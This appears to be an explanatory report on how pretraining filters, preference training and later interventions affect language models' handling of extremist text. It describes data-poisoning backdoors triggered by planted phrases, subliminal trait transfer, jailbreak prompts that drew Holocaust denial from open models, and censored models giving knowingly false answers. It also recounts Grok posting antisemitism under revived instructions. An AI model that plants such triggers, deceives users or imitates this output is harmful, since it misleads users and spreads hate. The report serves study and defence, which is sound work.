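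The two models began to differ when Lu and colleagues trained them further to give answers that people prefer. Although this training did not target safety, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32 percentage points in the model whose training had ended on web text, and by 24 points in the one whose training had ended on safety text. After reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, the rates fell by 17 and 6 points respectively.

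The order of the training text mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more models on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. On one set of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by 2.6 points for the model trained on the safety text last and by 12.7 points for the model trained on it first.

The model trained on safety text last also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on general tests. A separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were, so the main effect was to preserve the model's tendency to refuse.

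The effect also faded as the safety text made up less of the training data. When it equalled about 1 percent of the preceding tokens, it reduced the loss of refusal by 9 points, but at 0.0125 percent the reduction was only about half a point. For a model like Olmo 3, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, 1 percent would be 59 billion tokens. Lu and colleagues had only 219 million tokens of distinct safety text, so a developer would have to repeat it about 270 times or write much more.

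### One pamphlet

Suppose a corpus contains 50 copies of an extremist pamphlet, 40 identical and 10 lightly edited, and the model would normally read each copy once. Several histories quote and discuss the pamphlet. The table shows what each method would do with it. The expected effects are extrapolated from the experiments above, none of which used such a text.

| Method | What the model reads | Expected effect | Main weakness |
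|---|---|---|---|
| Give the websites that carry it a tenth of their weight | About 5 copies | Recitation much less likely, facts still available from the histories | Other pages on those sites also become rarer |
| Remove exact copies | 11 copies | Recitation less likely | The edited versions remain |
| Remove near-copies too | 1 copy | Recitation very unlikely, imitation little changed | The surviving copy may lack any commentary |
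| Move every copy to the start of training | 50 copies, all early | Recitation fades | A missed copy could refresh the model's memory |
| Tag its hostile sentences | 50 copies with tags | Less imitation in ordinary use, recognition intact | Anyone who controls the tag can reverse the effect |
| Rewrite it with context | 50 explanations of its claims | More knowledge, little recitation | Details may be lost or invented, and moderators need the original wording |
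| Insert comments | 50 copies with comments | Better judgment about its claims, recognition intact | Recitation still possible |

Developers can combine several of these methods. It would make sense to remove near-copies first, because labelling does not stop a model from memorising a text that appears 50 times in its training data. They could then tag or comment on the remaining copy, place it early in training, and give the histories more weight towards the end. That should preserve most of what a teacher or moderator needs from the model, but it would do little to reduce imitation.

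## How do human ratings make a model withhold what it knows?

Training on human ratings changes which answers a language model is likely to give. A model that could recite a manifesto before this training may decline to do so afterwards, but the training does not remove the manifesto from the model. Studies of an early OpenAI model and of Chinese chatbots found that the models kept abilities and knowledge they rarely showed.

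### Written answers, choices and policies

In one kind of annotation, a person writes an example answer. If the request is for the text of a manifesto, the answer might name the author, summarise the claims and explain what is wrong with them. Training then makes each token of that answer more probable, as in pretraining. The example gives the model one good response but no information about which responses to avoid.

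Annotators compare two answers and choose the better one. Writing a good summary of a manifesto takes some knowledge of the subject, but most people can see that the summary is a better answer than a recitation of the text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

To learn from the choices, developers commonly assume that each answer has a hidden score *r*, and that the probability of an annotator preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

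1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. In the older version of this training, a second model estimates these scores.

Annotators, or a language model in their place, can also judge answers by a written policy. *SpecEval* (2025) describes two such policies: Anthropic's "constitution", a set of principles used to train its Claude models, and OpenAI's "Model Spec", which covers topics ranging from extremist content to expressions of empathy.

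### One pair of answers

Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate model to estimate scores. Let *x* be the request, *y*₊ the preferred answer and *y*₋ the rejected one. Let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model in training gives answer *y*, and π₀(*y* | *x*) the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. The penalty for one pair is

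−log σ( β log [π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*)] )

Here σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely training has made an answer. The developers choose β, and a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

Suppose *x* is a request for the text of a manifesto. The rejected answer recites its first 50 tokens, and the preferred answer is a short summary with historical context. The starting model has memorised the passage well enough to give each token a probability of 90 percent, and β is 0.1. The table compares the model before training with the model after training has made the summary 20 times as likely and the recitation a thousandth as likely.

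| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the summary, relative to the start | 1 | 20 |
| Probability of the whole recitation | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
| Average probability of each recited token | 90% | 78% |
| Number inside σ | 0 | 0.99 |
| Penalty | 0.69 | 0.32 |

Before training, both fractions equal 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the penalty is −log σ(0) = 0.69. After training, the number inside σ is 0.1 × log 20 + 0.1 × log 1,000 = 0.30 + 0.69 = 0.99.

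Rafailov and colleagues also worked out that each pair's effect on the model is proportional to σ(−*z*), where *z* is the number inside σ. In this example, σ(−*z*) falls from 0.5 to 0.27. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. When the researchers left out this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

The penalty depends only on how the likelihood of the summary changes relative to that of the recitation. It would fall just as far if the summary became no more likely and the recitation became 20,000 times less likely. It would also fall if both became less likely, as long as the recitation's likelihood dropped by a larger factor. Some other answer would then become more likely, perhaps a refusal or something that no annotator has rated.

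### Why the text survives

After this training, the model almost never recites the passage, but it still gives the correct tokens an average probability of 78 percent. It has clearly memorised the passage, since the small models that Li and colleagues trained on ordinary web text typically gave the correct token a probability of only about 7 percent. The penalty depends only on the probability of the whole answer, so training could equally well reduce the penalty by making the first few tokens very unlikely and leaving the rest unchanged.

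The older method has the same property. Developers maximise the average score of the model's answers, minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best possible result is

π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal trained model is thus the starting model with every answer's probability multiplied by some factor. The factor can be extremely small, but it is never zero, so any answer that the starting model could give remains possible.

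The size of this effect depends heavily on how much the annotators agree. If 73 percent of them preferred the summary, the ideal model would make the recitation about 20,000 times less likely relative to the summary, as in the table. At 95 percent the factor would be about 6 trillion, but at 55 percent it would be only 7. If annotators disagree about what counts as extremist, the model will therefore withhold disputed texts only weakly. The developers' choice of β matters as much as agreement does. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 would reduce the factor at 73 percent agreement to about 140.

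Training on human ratings is also meant to preserve the model's knowledge. Rafailov and colleagues want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Their formulas describe only the answers, so training could still damage the stored text by accident. Finding out requires looking inside a trained model.

### What preference training did to GPT-2

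In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of GPT-2 medium before and after DPO. They made 24,576 pairs by having the model continue sentences from Wikipedia twice, once normally and once with a program steering it towards toxic language. DPO trains on these pairs in the same way as on human choices, although no person rated them. Training converged after only about 6,000 pairs.

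The researchers then gave the model 1,199 prompts known to draw out extremely toxic text. Its average toxicity score from Perspective fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 21.7 to 23.3, a small loss of general ability.

Lee and colleagues had already located some of the components that produced toxic words. Each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers has 4,096 vectors, lists of numbers that the layer adds to the model's internal activity in varying amounts. Adding a vector makes certain tokens more likely. The researchers trained a classifier on more than 500,000 labelled comments to find a direction for toxicity, and picked out 128 vectors that pointed in a similar direction. Several of these mainly promoted swear words and insults.

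DPO barely changed the vectors. Instead, small shifts throughout the model moved its internal activity away from the regions that trigger them, so the layers added the vectors less often and in smaller amounts. Lee and colleagues conclude that the training bypassed the model's toxic abilities rather than removing them.

Fine-tuning often changes parameters only slightly, so the similarity of the vectors is weak evidence by itself. A simple adjustment to the trained model reactivated the vectors and brought the toxic output back, which is stronger evidence. But GPT-2 medium is tiny by present standards, and the experiment tested only toxic language, not whether a model keeps facts or memorised passages.

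### False answers from models that know better

Developers of Chinese chatbots, who have to meet legal requirements on political content, train their models to avoid or distort certain subjects. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two of these models, the 32-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.

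The researchers had another model write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the Falun Gong religious movement and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The larger Qwen3 model answered all 960 questions five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions it answered least accurately and used 90 of them for the main test. To mark the answers, they extracted more than 1,500 facts from the responses of GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model without this censorship, and had a third model check each fact.

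The Qwen3 models often answered falsely, but sometimes answered the same question correctly. In a typical false answer, the larger model said the Chinese government had always protected Uyghur culture, but it occasionally gave correct answers that mentioned facts contradicting this. When asked to classify their own answers as true or false, the models did almost as well as an uncensored model, which they could hardly have done if they had never learned the facts.

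The experiment doesn't show how much the models withhold overall, because Casademunt and colleagues favored questions that drew a mixture of true and false answers over questions that the models always refused. The marking relied on other models throughout, so some of the "facts" may be wrong.

It is also unclear how many of the false answers come from post-training. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (Sanchez, 2026) tested the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 31 facts about sensitive Chinese topics. Each test compared the probability of a true statement with those of false alternatives, such as official claims.

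| Tone of the true statement | Facts tested | True statement most probable |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 | 8 |
| Pointed | 9 | 2 |
| Accusatory | 8 | 3 |
| Provocative | 5 | 1 |
| All | 31 | 14 |

Sanchez describes this pattern as suppression of knowledge the model has. But human ratings are an unlikely cause, because this was a base model. Instead, the corpus may have contained many official statements and few sharply worded criticisms. The test is also rough, because a long statement has a lower total probability than a short one, whether or not it is true.

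DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can compare the reasoning with the answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China and had the model comment on each in Chinese. For 12 topics, it returned neither reasoning nor an answer. For another 72, about 11 percent, the reasoning contained key terms from the request, but the answer had none of them. Neither happened with any of the 20 comparison topics, such as the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics. Topics about the legal system, politics and history were the most affected.

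The key terms came from the request, so finding them in the reasoning shows that the model had processed the question, not that it knew the answer. A second comparison, between the actual answers and those one would expect from the reasoning, is more revealing. The actual answers tended to leave out references to government accountability, transparency and civic mobilisation.

Qiu and colleagues could not tell whether the omissions came from the corpus, from fine-tuning or from a separate filter. For four of the 12 topics that got no answer, DeepSeek's service returned an error message about risky content, which suggests a filter outside the model. The Chinese models are therefore good evidence that a model can withhold what it knows, but weaker evidence that human ratings cause it to do so.

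### What OpenAI's policy allows

For extremist texts, a developer's policy determines which of two answers an annotator should prefer. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a model must not create content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence", but it may discuss such agendas critically or factually, for example in news, history or education. The rule belongs to the Spec's highest level, so neither users nor companies that build products on the model can override it. The table describes some of OpenAI's examples.

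| Request | Acceptable answer | Unacceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| A pamphlet to recruit young people for the Islamic State (ISIS) | A refusal that explains how such pamphlets work and how to counter them | The pamphlet, even with a disclaimer |
| An example of propaganda that dehumanises an ethnic group, with an explanation of the harm | A very short quotation, labelled as propaganda and criticised | The same quotation, described only as a common slogan of its time |
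| Guidance for someone who is considering joining ISIS | Facts that discourage it, and a suggestion to talk to someone | An account of the stages by which people usually join |

In the second example, both answers contain the same quotation, and only the commentary makes one of them acceptable. In the third, the unacceptable answer would suit a teacher preparing a lesson on radicalisation. The model has to infer who is asking, and annotators who see only a short request have to guess too.

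A separate rule helps moderators by letting a model translate, summarise or classify restricted or sensitive text that a user supplies, as long as the model adds no new material of that kind. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, and it names content moderation as a legitimate use. But it makes no exception for good causes, so the model may not write new propaganda even for a moderation team that wants to test its classifier.

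The extremism rule covers only agendas that promote violence, so it is narrower than the definitions Nikolaev and Mattheis used. Another rule forbids hateful content about groups defined by race, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits. A polite essay in favour of abolishing elections might break neither rule. The Spec also allows political persuasion for a general audience, but not messages tailored to sway a particular person or demographic group.

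None of the examples involves reciting a long extremist text. For songs under copyright, the Spec has the model decline to give the full lyrics and offer an analysis of their themes. That rule would not cover the German text of *Mein Kampf*, whose copyright has expired. The response to a request for a whole chapter would therefore depend on the rules about extremism and hate. A chapter without commentary resembles the uncommented quotation that OpenAI forbids, while a few sentences with criticism resemble the kind it allows. It is harder to say how a model should treat a request for the chapter with full scholarly notes, as in the Munich edition.

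OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version is organised around five values so that models can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. One value is minimising harm, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences.

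The rule on extremism has probably not changed much. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, with the same "red line" principles. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give no guidance on hard cases. The older examples about extremism partly share this weakness, since most annotators would find a recruitment pamphlet easy to judge.

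Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution as emphasising character and virtue, whereas OpenAI's document sets out rules of action. A model trained on character might cope better with a case nobody foresaw, such as the annotated chapter, but outsiders would find it harder to check whether its answer followed the policy.

A model can withhold information without misleading anyone. When local law requires a model to leave something out, OpenAI's policy has the model state what kind of information is missing and why, so a student reading the answer knows to look elsewhere. The Qwen3 models have given some fluent but false answers about Tiananmen Square, and a student who got one of those would not know to do so.

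### Antisemitic output from seven open models

Only tests can show whether a model follows its developer's policy. In *Guardrail Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Language Models*, a 2026 Hawaii conference paper, Münker and Sartori tested seven downloadable models from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral. They used prompts designed to get past the models' safeguards and collected 100 outputs from each model. A classifier trained on tweets then scored every output from 0 to 1 for hate speech and for offensive language.

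Google's Gemma 2 27B had the highest average score for hate speech, at 0.691, followed by Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at 0.377. The other five models ranged from 0.162 to 0.289. For offensive language, Gemma 2 27B scored 0.641 and the others scored between 0.221 and 0.448. Within both the Gemma and Llama families, the larger model did worse.

Some outputs denied the Holocaust in an academic style. Llama 3.1 70B cited well-known Holocaust deniers as scholars and recommended the white supremacist forum Stormfront as a reputable source. Other outputs used the slang and hashtags of online conspiracy theorists. The models had all been through post-training, so post-training had not removed their ability to imitate extremist writing.

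The scores are less useful for comparing the models, because Münker and Sartori adapted their prompts to each one, and a high score may partly reflect a better prompt. They give no scores for ordinary requests, which would show how often a normal user might see such text. All seven models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

Because the outputs are coherent and varied in style, Münker and Sartori infer that the models trained on a good deal of organised extremist literature. That is plausible, especially for the slang, but they did not inspect the training data. Histories, encyclopedias and reports on extremism describe the same conspiracy theories and name the same deniers, so a model could have combined what it learned from these sources with the ordinary style of an academic article.

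They also contrast their results with Meta's promise that its assistant will summarise the relevant points of view on debated policy issues instead of offering a single opinion. This is a poor standard for answers about Holocaust denial, which is not one side of a policy debate. An answer that gave the deniers' case and the historians' case equal space would satisfy the promise and still be badly wrong.

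The Anti-Defamation League tested commercial models on recognition, whereas Münker and Sartori tested imitation under pressure. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, so a developer who wants a model to be useful to moderators has to run both kinds of test.

### Can a finished model still recite a book?

Post-training can also cause tests for recitation to miss text the model has memorized. Before preference training, the passage in the worked example has a probability of 0.5 percent, above Cooper and colleagues' 0.1 percent threshold for counting as extractable. Afterwards its probability is 0.0005 percent, far below the threshold, although the model still assigns each correct token a much higher probability than it would in an unfamiliar text.

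A test that reports only whether passages exceed the threshold would therefore give the same result for a model that never memorised the manifesto and one that memorised it but learned to withhold it. Developers can tell the two apart by running the same test on the base model, or by looking at the average probability per token as well as the total. Outsiders can do this only if the developer publishes the model's parameters, and they can compare it with the base model only if the developer publishes that too.

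Cooper and colleagues' most striking results concern novels and are weak evidence about extremist texts. *Mein Kampf* has several English translations, each worded differently. If the training data contained fifty copies divided among five translations, the model would see each translation only about ten times. The German original has a single wording, so a German passage might well be easier to extract than an English one, at least from a model trained on enough German web pages.

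## How does removed or withheld material come back?

Material that developers filter out of a corpus, or train a model to withhold, can return in several ways. A search tool or a user can supply the text. A model can work out a missing fact from hints in other documents, or pick up a trait from text that another model wrote. Outsiders can plant documents where developers will collect them, and anyone can train an open model further. For extremist texts, supplied text and further training are the biggest problems, because both take little skill and have already led to extremist output in public.

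### Search results and supplied documents

Many chatbots can search the web or read a file that a user uploads. The chatbot program adds the retrieved text to the model's input, and the model uses it to answer. This doesn't change the model's parameters, but during the conversation the text can replace much of what a filter removed. This happened when O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the abstracts of removed papers.

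A search tool can also let a model recite text that was withheld from training. A model that was never trained on *Mein Kampf* can copy a chapter from a web page, unless the search tool excludes the page or post-training has taught the model not to copy it. Search also makes imitation easier, because a page of forum posts gives the model dozens of examples to continue.

Controlling how a model uses extremist search results makes more sense than filtering them with a classifier. The classifier would make the same mistakes on search results as on a training corpus, and a moderator who asks about a manifesto needs the page. Developers could, for example, instruct the model to describe and assess retrieved text without adopting its tone. In July 2025, one company's chatbot had almost the opposite instruction.

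### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, replies to users' posts on the social network X. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) describes how Grok began posting extreme antisemitism and conspiracy theories about Jewish people, and called itself "MechaHitler". *When AI goes full Nazi*, from the Australian watchdog Online Hate Prevention Institute, adds that Grok praised Hitler and used coded phrases for Jewish influence. xAI temporarily shut the chatbot down and removed recent posts.

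In an apology on 12 July, xAI blamed an update to code outside the language model. The update had been active for 16 hours and had revived old instructions, including one not to fear offending people who are politically correct and another to reflect the tone of the post that Grok was answering. According to xAI, the chatbot then echoed extremist views from users' posts.

The instructions had Grok match the tone of a conversation, and some of the posts it read were hateful. xAI called the fault independent of the underlying language model. That may be right about what changed that week, but a model can write fluent antisemitism only if it has learned how. Some of the coded phrases may have come from the posts and others from training, and screenshots can't show which. xAI could test this by giving the model the same conversations without the old instructions, and then with neutral posts in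 place of the hateful ones. Any antisemitism that remained would most likely come from training.

OHPI attributes the replies to antisemitic myths in the training data, but it had not seen the data. It also suggests that training data from far-right conspiracy sites led to Grok's posts in May 2025 about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said those posts appeared because someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. Outsiders who see only the output can easily mistake one cause for the other.

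The incident then came back through search. The researcher Simon Willison found that Grok checked Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, Techdirt reports. xAI acknowledged this and a second fault. When users asked the newest version of Grok for its surname, it searched the web and found a meme about the earlier posts, in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had already removed the old instructions, but jokes and news about the posts were still online, and no filter on the training corpus would have stopped Grok from finding them.

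IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) covers a later incident, in which Grok also called for an assassination. Grok's own output attributed the incident to a prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. That explanation may be correct, but a chatbot generates explanations of its mistakes the same way it generates any other text, often without access to the records that would show the cause.

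### Working out missing facts

Even without a search tool, a model may be able to reconstruct a fact that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave five well-known cities meaningless names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements about each city's distance or direction from other cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. One distance places the unknown city on a circle, and several circles cross at a single point. No document gave the city's real name, but the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris, say which country it was in and name a typical food.

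The model seems to have worked this out during training. It did much worse when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt and didn't let it reason in writing. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they compared, so more capable models may be better at this. But the ability was unreliable, and in a similar test with mathematical functions, the model failed to learn some of them.

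Later studies removed real facts from training data. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that removing documents relevant to a fact consistently made models less likely to learn it, but did not always prevent it. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), the researchers deleted Persian sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as a person and a birthplace. The model still got many of the facts right in Persian. Deleting text more broadly, based on the subject of each fact, lowered accuracy, whereas deleting a similar amount of random text barely changed it. A filter that removes only explicit statements of a fact can therefore leave enough evidence for a model to learn it.

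A model hardly needs to infer an extremist ideology, because histories and news reports state its main beliefs openly. The more worrying possibility is that a model infers a character from harmless details. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 outdated names of American birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 90 individually harmless answers that fitted Hitler's biography, none of which was enough to identify him. The model adopted a Hitler persona. A filter that judged each answer separately would probably have passed them all.

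Such effects are hard to predict. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned two copies of a model on fewer than 100 examples each, so that one favoured teams from the American South and the other favoured teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both models' political answers changed substantially, but in similar ways and without a clear political lean. The models also became less coherent and sometimes rejected their own ratings when Terry asked for a reason, so some of the change may be noise.

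### Traits hidden in harmless text

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, such as Maini and colleagues' 100 billion tokens of rewritten web pages. This text can carry a trait that no reader would notice. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues introduced this effect, called "subliminal learning". Cloud's team instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the lists. The student then chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers trained to give harmful answers also passed on that tendency, even after the team removed numbers with negative associations.

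*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) outlines Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters. In simplified form, let δ be the small change in parameters that gives the teacher its trait. A change *d* in the student's parameters alters its output on number prompts by about *Jd*, where *J* is a matrix that depends only on the shared starting model and the prompts. Training reduces the squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's, ½‖*Jd* − *J*δ‖². From *d* = 0, the first small step changes the student's parameters by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ, where η is the step size. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

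δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*δ) = η‖*J*δ‖² ≥ 0

The step can't point away from the teacher's change and usually points partly towards it, even though the prompts are only about numbers. The student therefore tends to pick up other effects of δ, such as the preference for owls. But in most of these experiments, an instruction gives the teacher its trait without changing its parameters, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

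Gisler and colleagues used a teacher model with a preference for dolphins to paraphrase ordinary sentences unrelated to animals. They used other models to discard any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training a student model on the remaining paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points. When the teacher paraphrased sentences insulting dolphins, the student's preference still rose by 18 points. The effect was smaller for eagles, slight for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

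Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it occurred only with LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by training a small add-on instead of the original parameters. It disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters, and largely disappeared when the student model's instructions during testing differed from those during training.

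Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that LoRA itself is responsible in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with all its weights trained named the cat as its favourite animal 3 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for a student with the smallest LoRA add-on. But training all the weights also transferred the preference when the researchers used far more distinct lists, while repeating a small set did not have the same effect. Their results suggest that restricting how freely a student can fit its training examples tends to strengthen the transfer, though the researchers leave open when such restrictions might weaken it.

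The effect is strongest between copies of one model. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different models. In a related method called phantom transfer, biases do pass between model families through ordinary written answers. The original study found no reliable way to detect these biases in the data, but Feng and colleagues cite later work in which people and models often detected them. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) also presents a method that can identify and prevent subliminal transfer without making the student worse at its task.

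A hidden extremist bias is therefore a minor risk in a corpus of human writing, and a more serious one when a company trains a model on its predecessor's output. These experiments mostly used fine-tuning to transfer harmless preferences, so they don't show whether an ideology would transfer through pretraining on text from thousands of sources. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each text and testing that model for unwanted traits. A developer who has a model rewrite extremist pages as history lessons should do this anyway, because a biased model could also slant the content visibly.

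### A few planted documents

Someone can also change a model deliberately by publishing documents for developers to collect, which researchers call data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on up to 260 billion tokens. They added documents in which gibberish followed a particular phrase. The attack failed with 100 of these documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally without it.

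The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens. To separate the effect of corpus size from that of model size, the researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. The number of planted documents still mattered much more than their share. The researchers did not test whether the behaviour survived post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a different planted behaviour could survive post-training when the planted text made up 0.1 percent of the corpus. Their largest model still showed the behaviour in some tests when the share was 0.0005 percent.

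These results seem to contradict *No Safe Dose*, where the same 96,000 unsafe images had more influence in a small dataset than in a large one. Both can be true, because the gibberish depended on a rare cue and the unsafe images did not. Suppose a corpus has *b* documents with some unwanted behaviour and *N* others. If the model imitates its training data, then

probability of the behaviour after an ordinary prompt ≈ *b* / (*b* + *N*)

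probability of the behaviour after the cue ≈ *b* / (*b* + *c*)

where *c* is the number of other documents that contain the cue. With 250 planted documents among 250 million, the first probability is one in a million, and it keeps falling as the corpus grows. But if the cue is an invented phrase, *c* is 0 and the second probability is close to 1 in a corpus of any size. The model only needs enough examples to learn the connection, which would explain why 250 documents worked and 100 did not. The prompts in the image experiment presumably used words that also described many safe images, so *c* was large and the share mattered.

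Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied a text version of the case without a cue. They replaced part of a language model's corpus with bad text and measured how much worse the model predicted clean text. The damage rose roughly as a power of the bad text's share. They kept the total amount of text fixed, so the number and share of bad documents rose together, and the experiment can't show which caused the damage.

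Adding clean text can even strengthen a cue's effect. Clarke and colleagues instructed a teacher model to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users named Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without that instruction, the student answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. They found the same pattern in several other settings.

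| Behaviour when the cue is present | Planted examples only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving harmful answers after training on examples of cheating | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading other handwritten digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues suggest a simple explanation. Let *a* be how strongly the model links German with number lists, and *m* how strongly it links German with the name Michael. Number lists and the name always occur together in the planted examples, so training determines only the sum *a* + *m*, and *a* makes up most of it. The test questions mention Michael but don't involve number lists, so only *m* matters, and it is small. Training on clean lists without the name weakens the link between number lists and German. This pushes *a* towards 0, so *m* must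 grow to account for the German in the planted examples.

The effect needed a minimum number of planted examples, as well as clean examples of a similar kind, so a developer who tested the planted lists by training a model on them alone would have found nothing wrong. Adding unrelated text weakened the effect.

Extremist code words may act as natural cues, although none of these experiments tested them. If nearly every document with a certain term is hostile, a model may continue in the same style whenever a user types it, however large the corpus is. A filter that caught 95 percent of the roughly 2 million documents with extremist narratives or hate speech in Dolma would leave 100,000, and some of the rarer terms could easily appear in 250 of them. Developers could reduce the risk by increasing *c*. If 1,000 glossaries, news reports and court records also used the term, the second formula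 would give a probability of 20 percent. A blocklist that removed those pages but missed some of the hostile ones would increase the risk.

### Training an open model further

People who want an extremist model can download an open model and fine-tune it, without having to influence a developer's training data. In 2022 the YouTuber and machine learning researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He named the model GPT-4chan and ran bots that used it to write tens of thousands of posts on the same board. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, disabled downloads, but people who already had a copy could keep using it.

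More recent documented cases mostly involve other harms. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and that others have adapted models for malicious tasks. Modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The same method could be used for other purposes.

Neither filtering nor post-training offers much protection against extremists who train a model further. Filtering can slow a model's learning of dangerous biology, but extremists have plenty of text to train on and want a style more than precise knowledge. *Mein Kampf* alone is longer than the 100,000 tokens that Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed to catch up on medical papers.

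A company that keeps its model on its own computers can correct mistakes after release. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can take down an extremist version of such a model, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan, but that only makes it harder to find.

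## Who decides what is removed?

In China, the government lists the kinds of text that companies must keep out of training data. The European Union mostly leaves that choice to companies, but requires them to publish a general description of how they remove illegal content. Where no such law applies, companies set their own rules and decide how much to disclose. The filters work in much the same way everywhere, and the same methods can remove terrorist propaganda or political dissent.

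### China's list of risks

China's main rules are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly covers AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and supports their registration with the authorities. Government institutes drafted it with universities and companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei.

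An appendix lists 31 risks, 29 of which make a text "illegal and unhealthy". One group contains eight violations of "socialist core values", including promoting terrorism or extremism, promoting ethnic hatred, inciting people to subvert state power, and harming the national image. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and violations of personal rights such as privacy.

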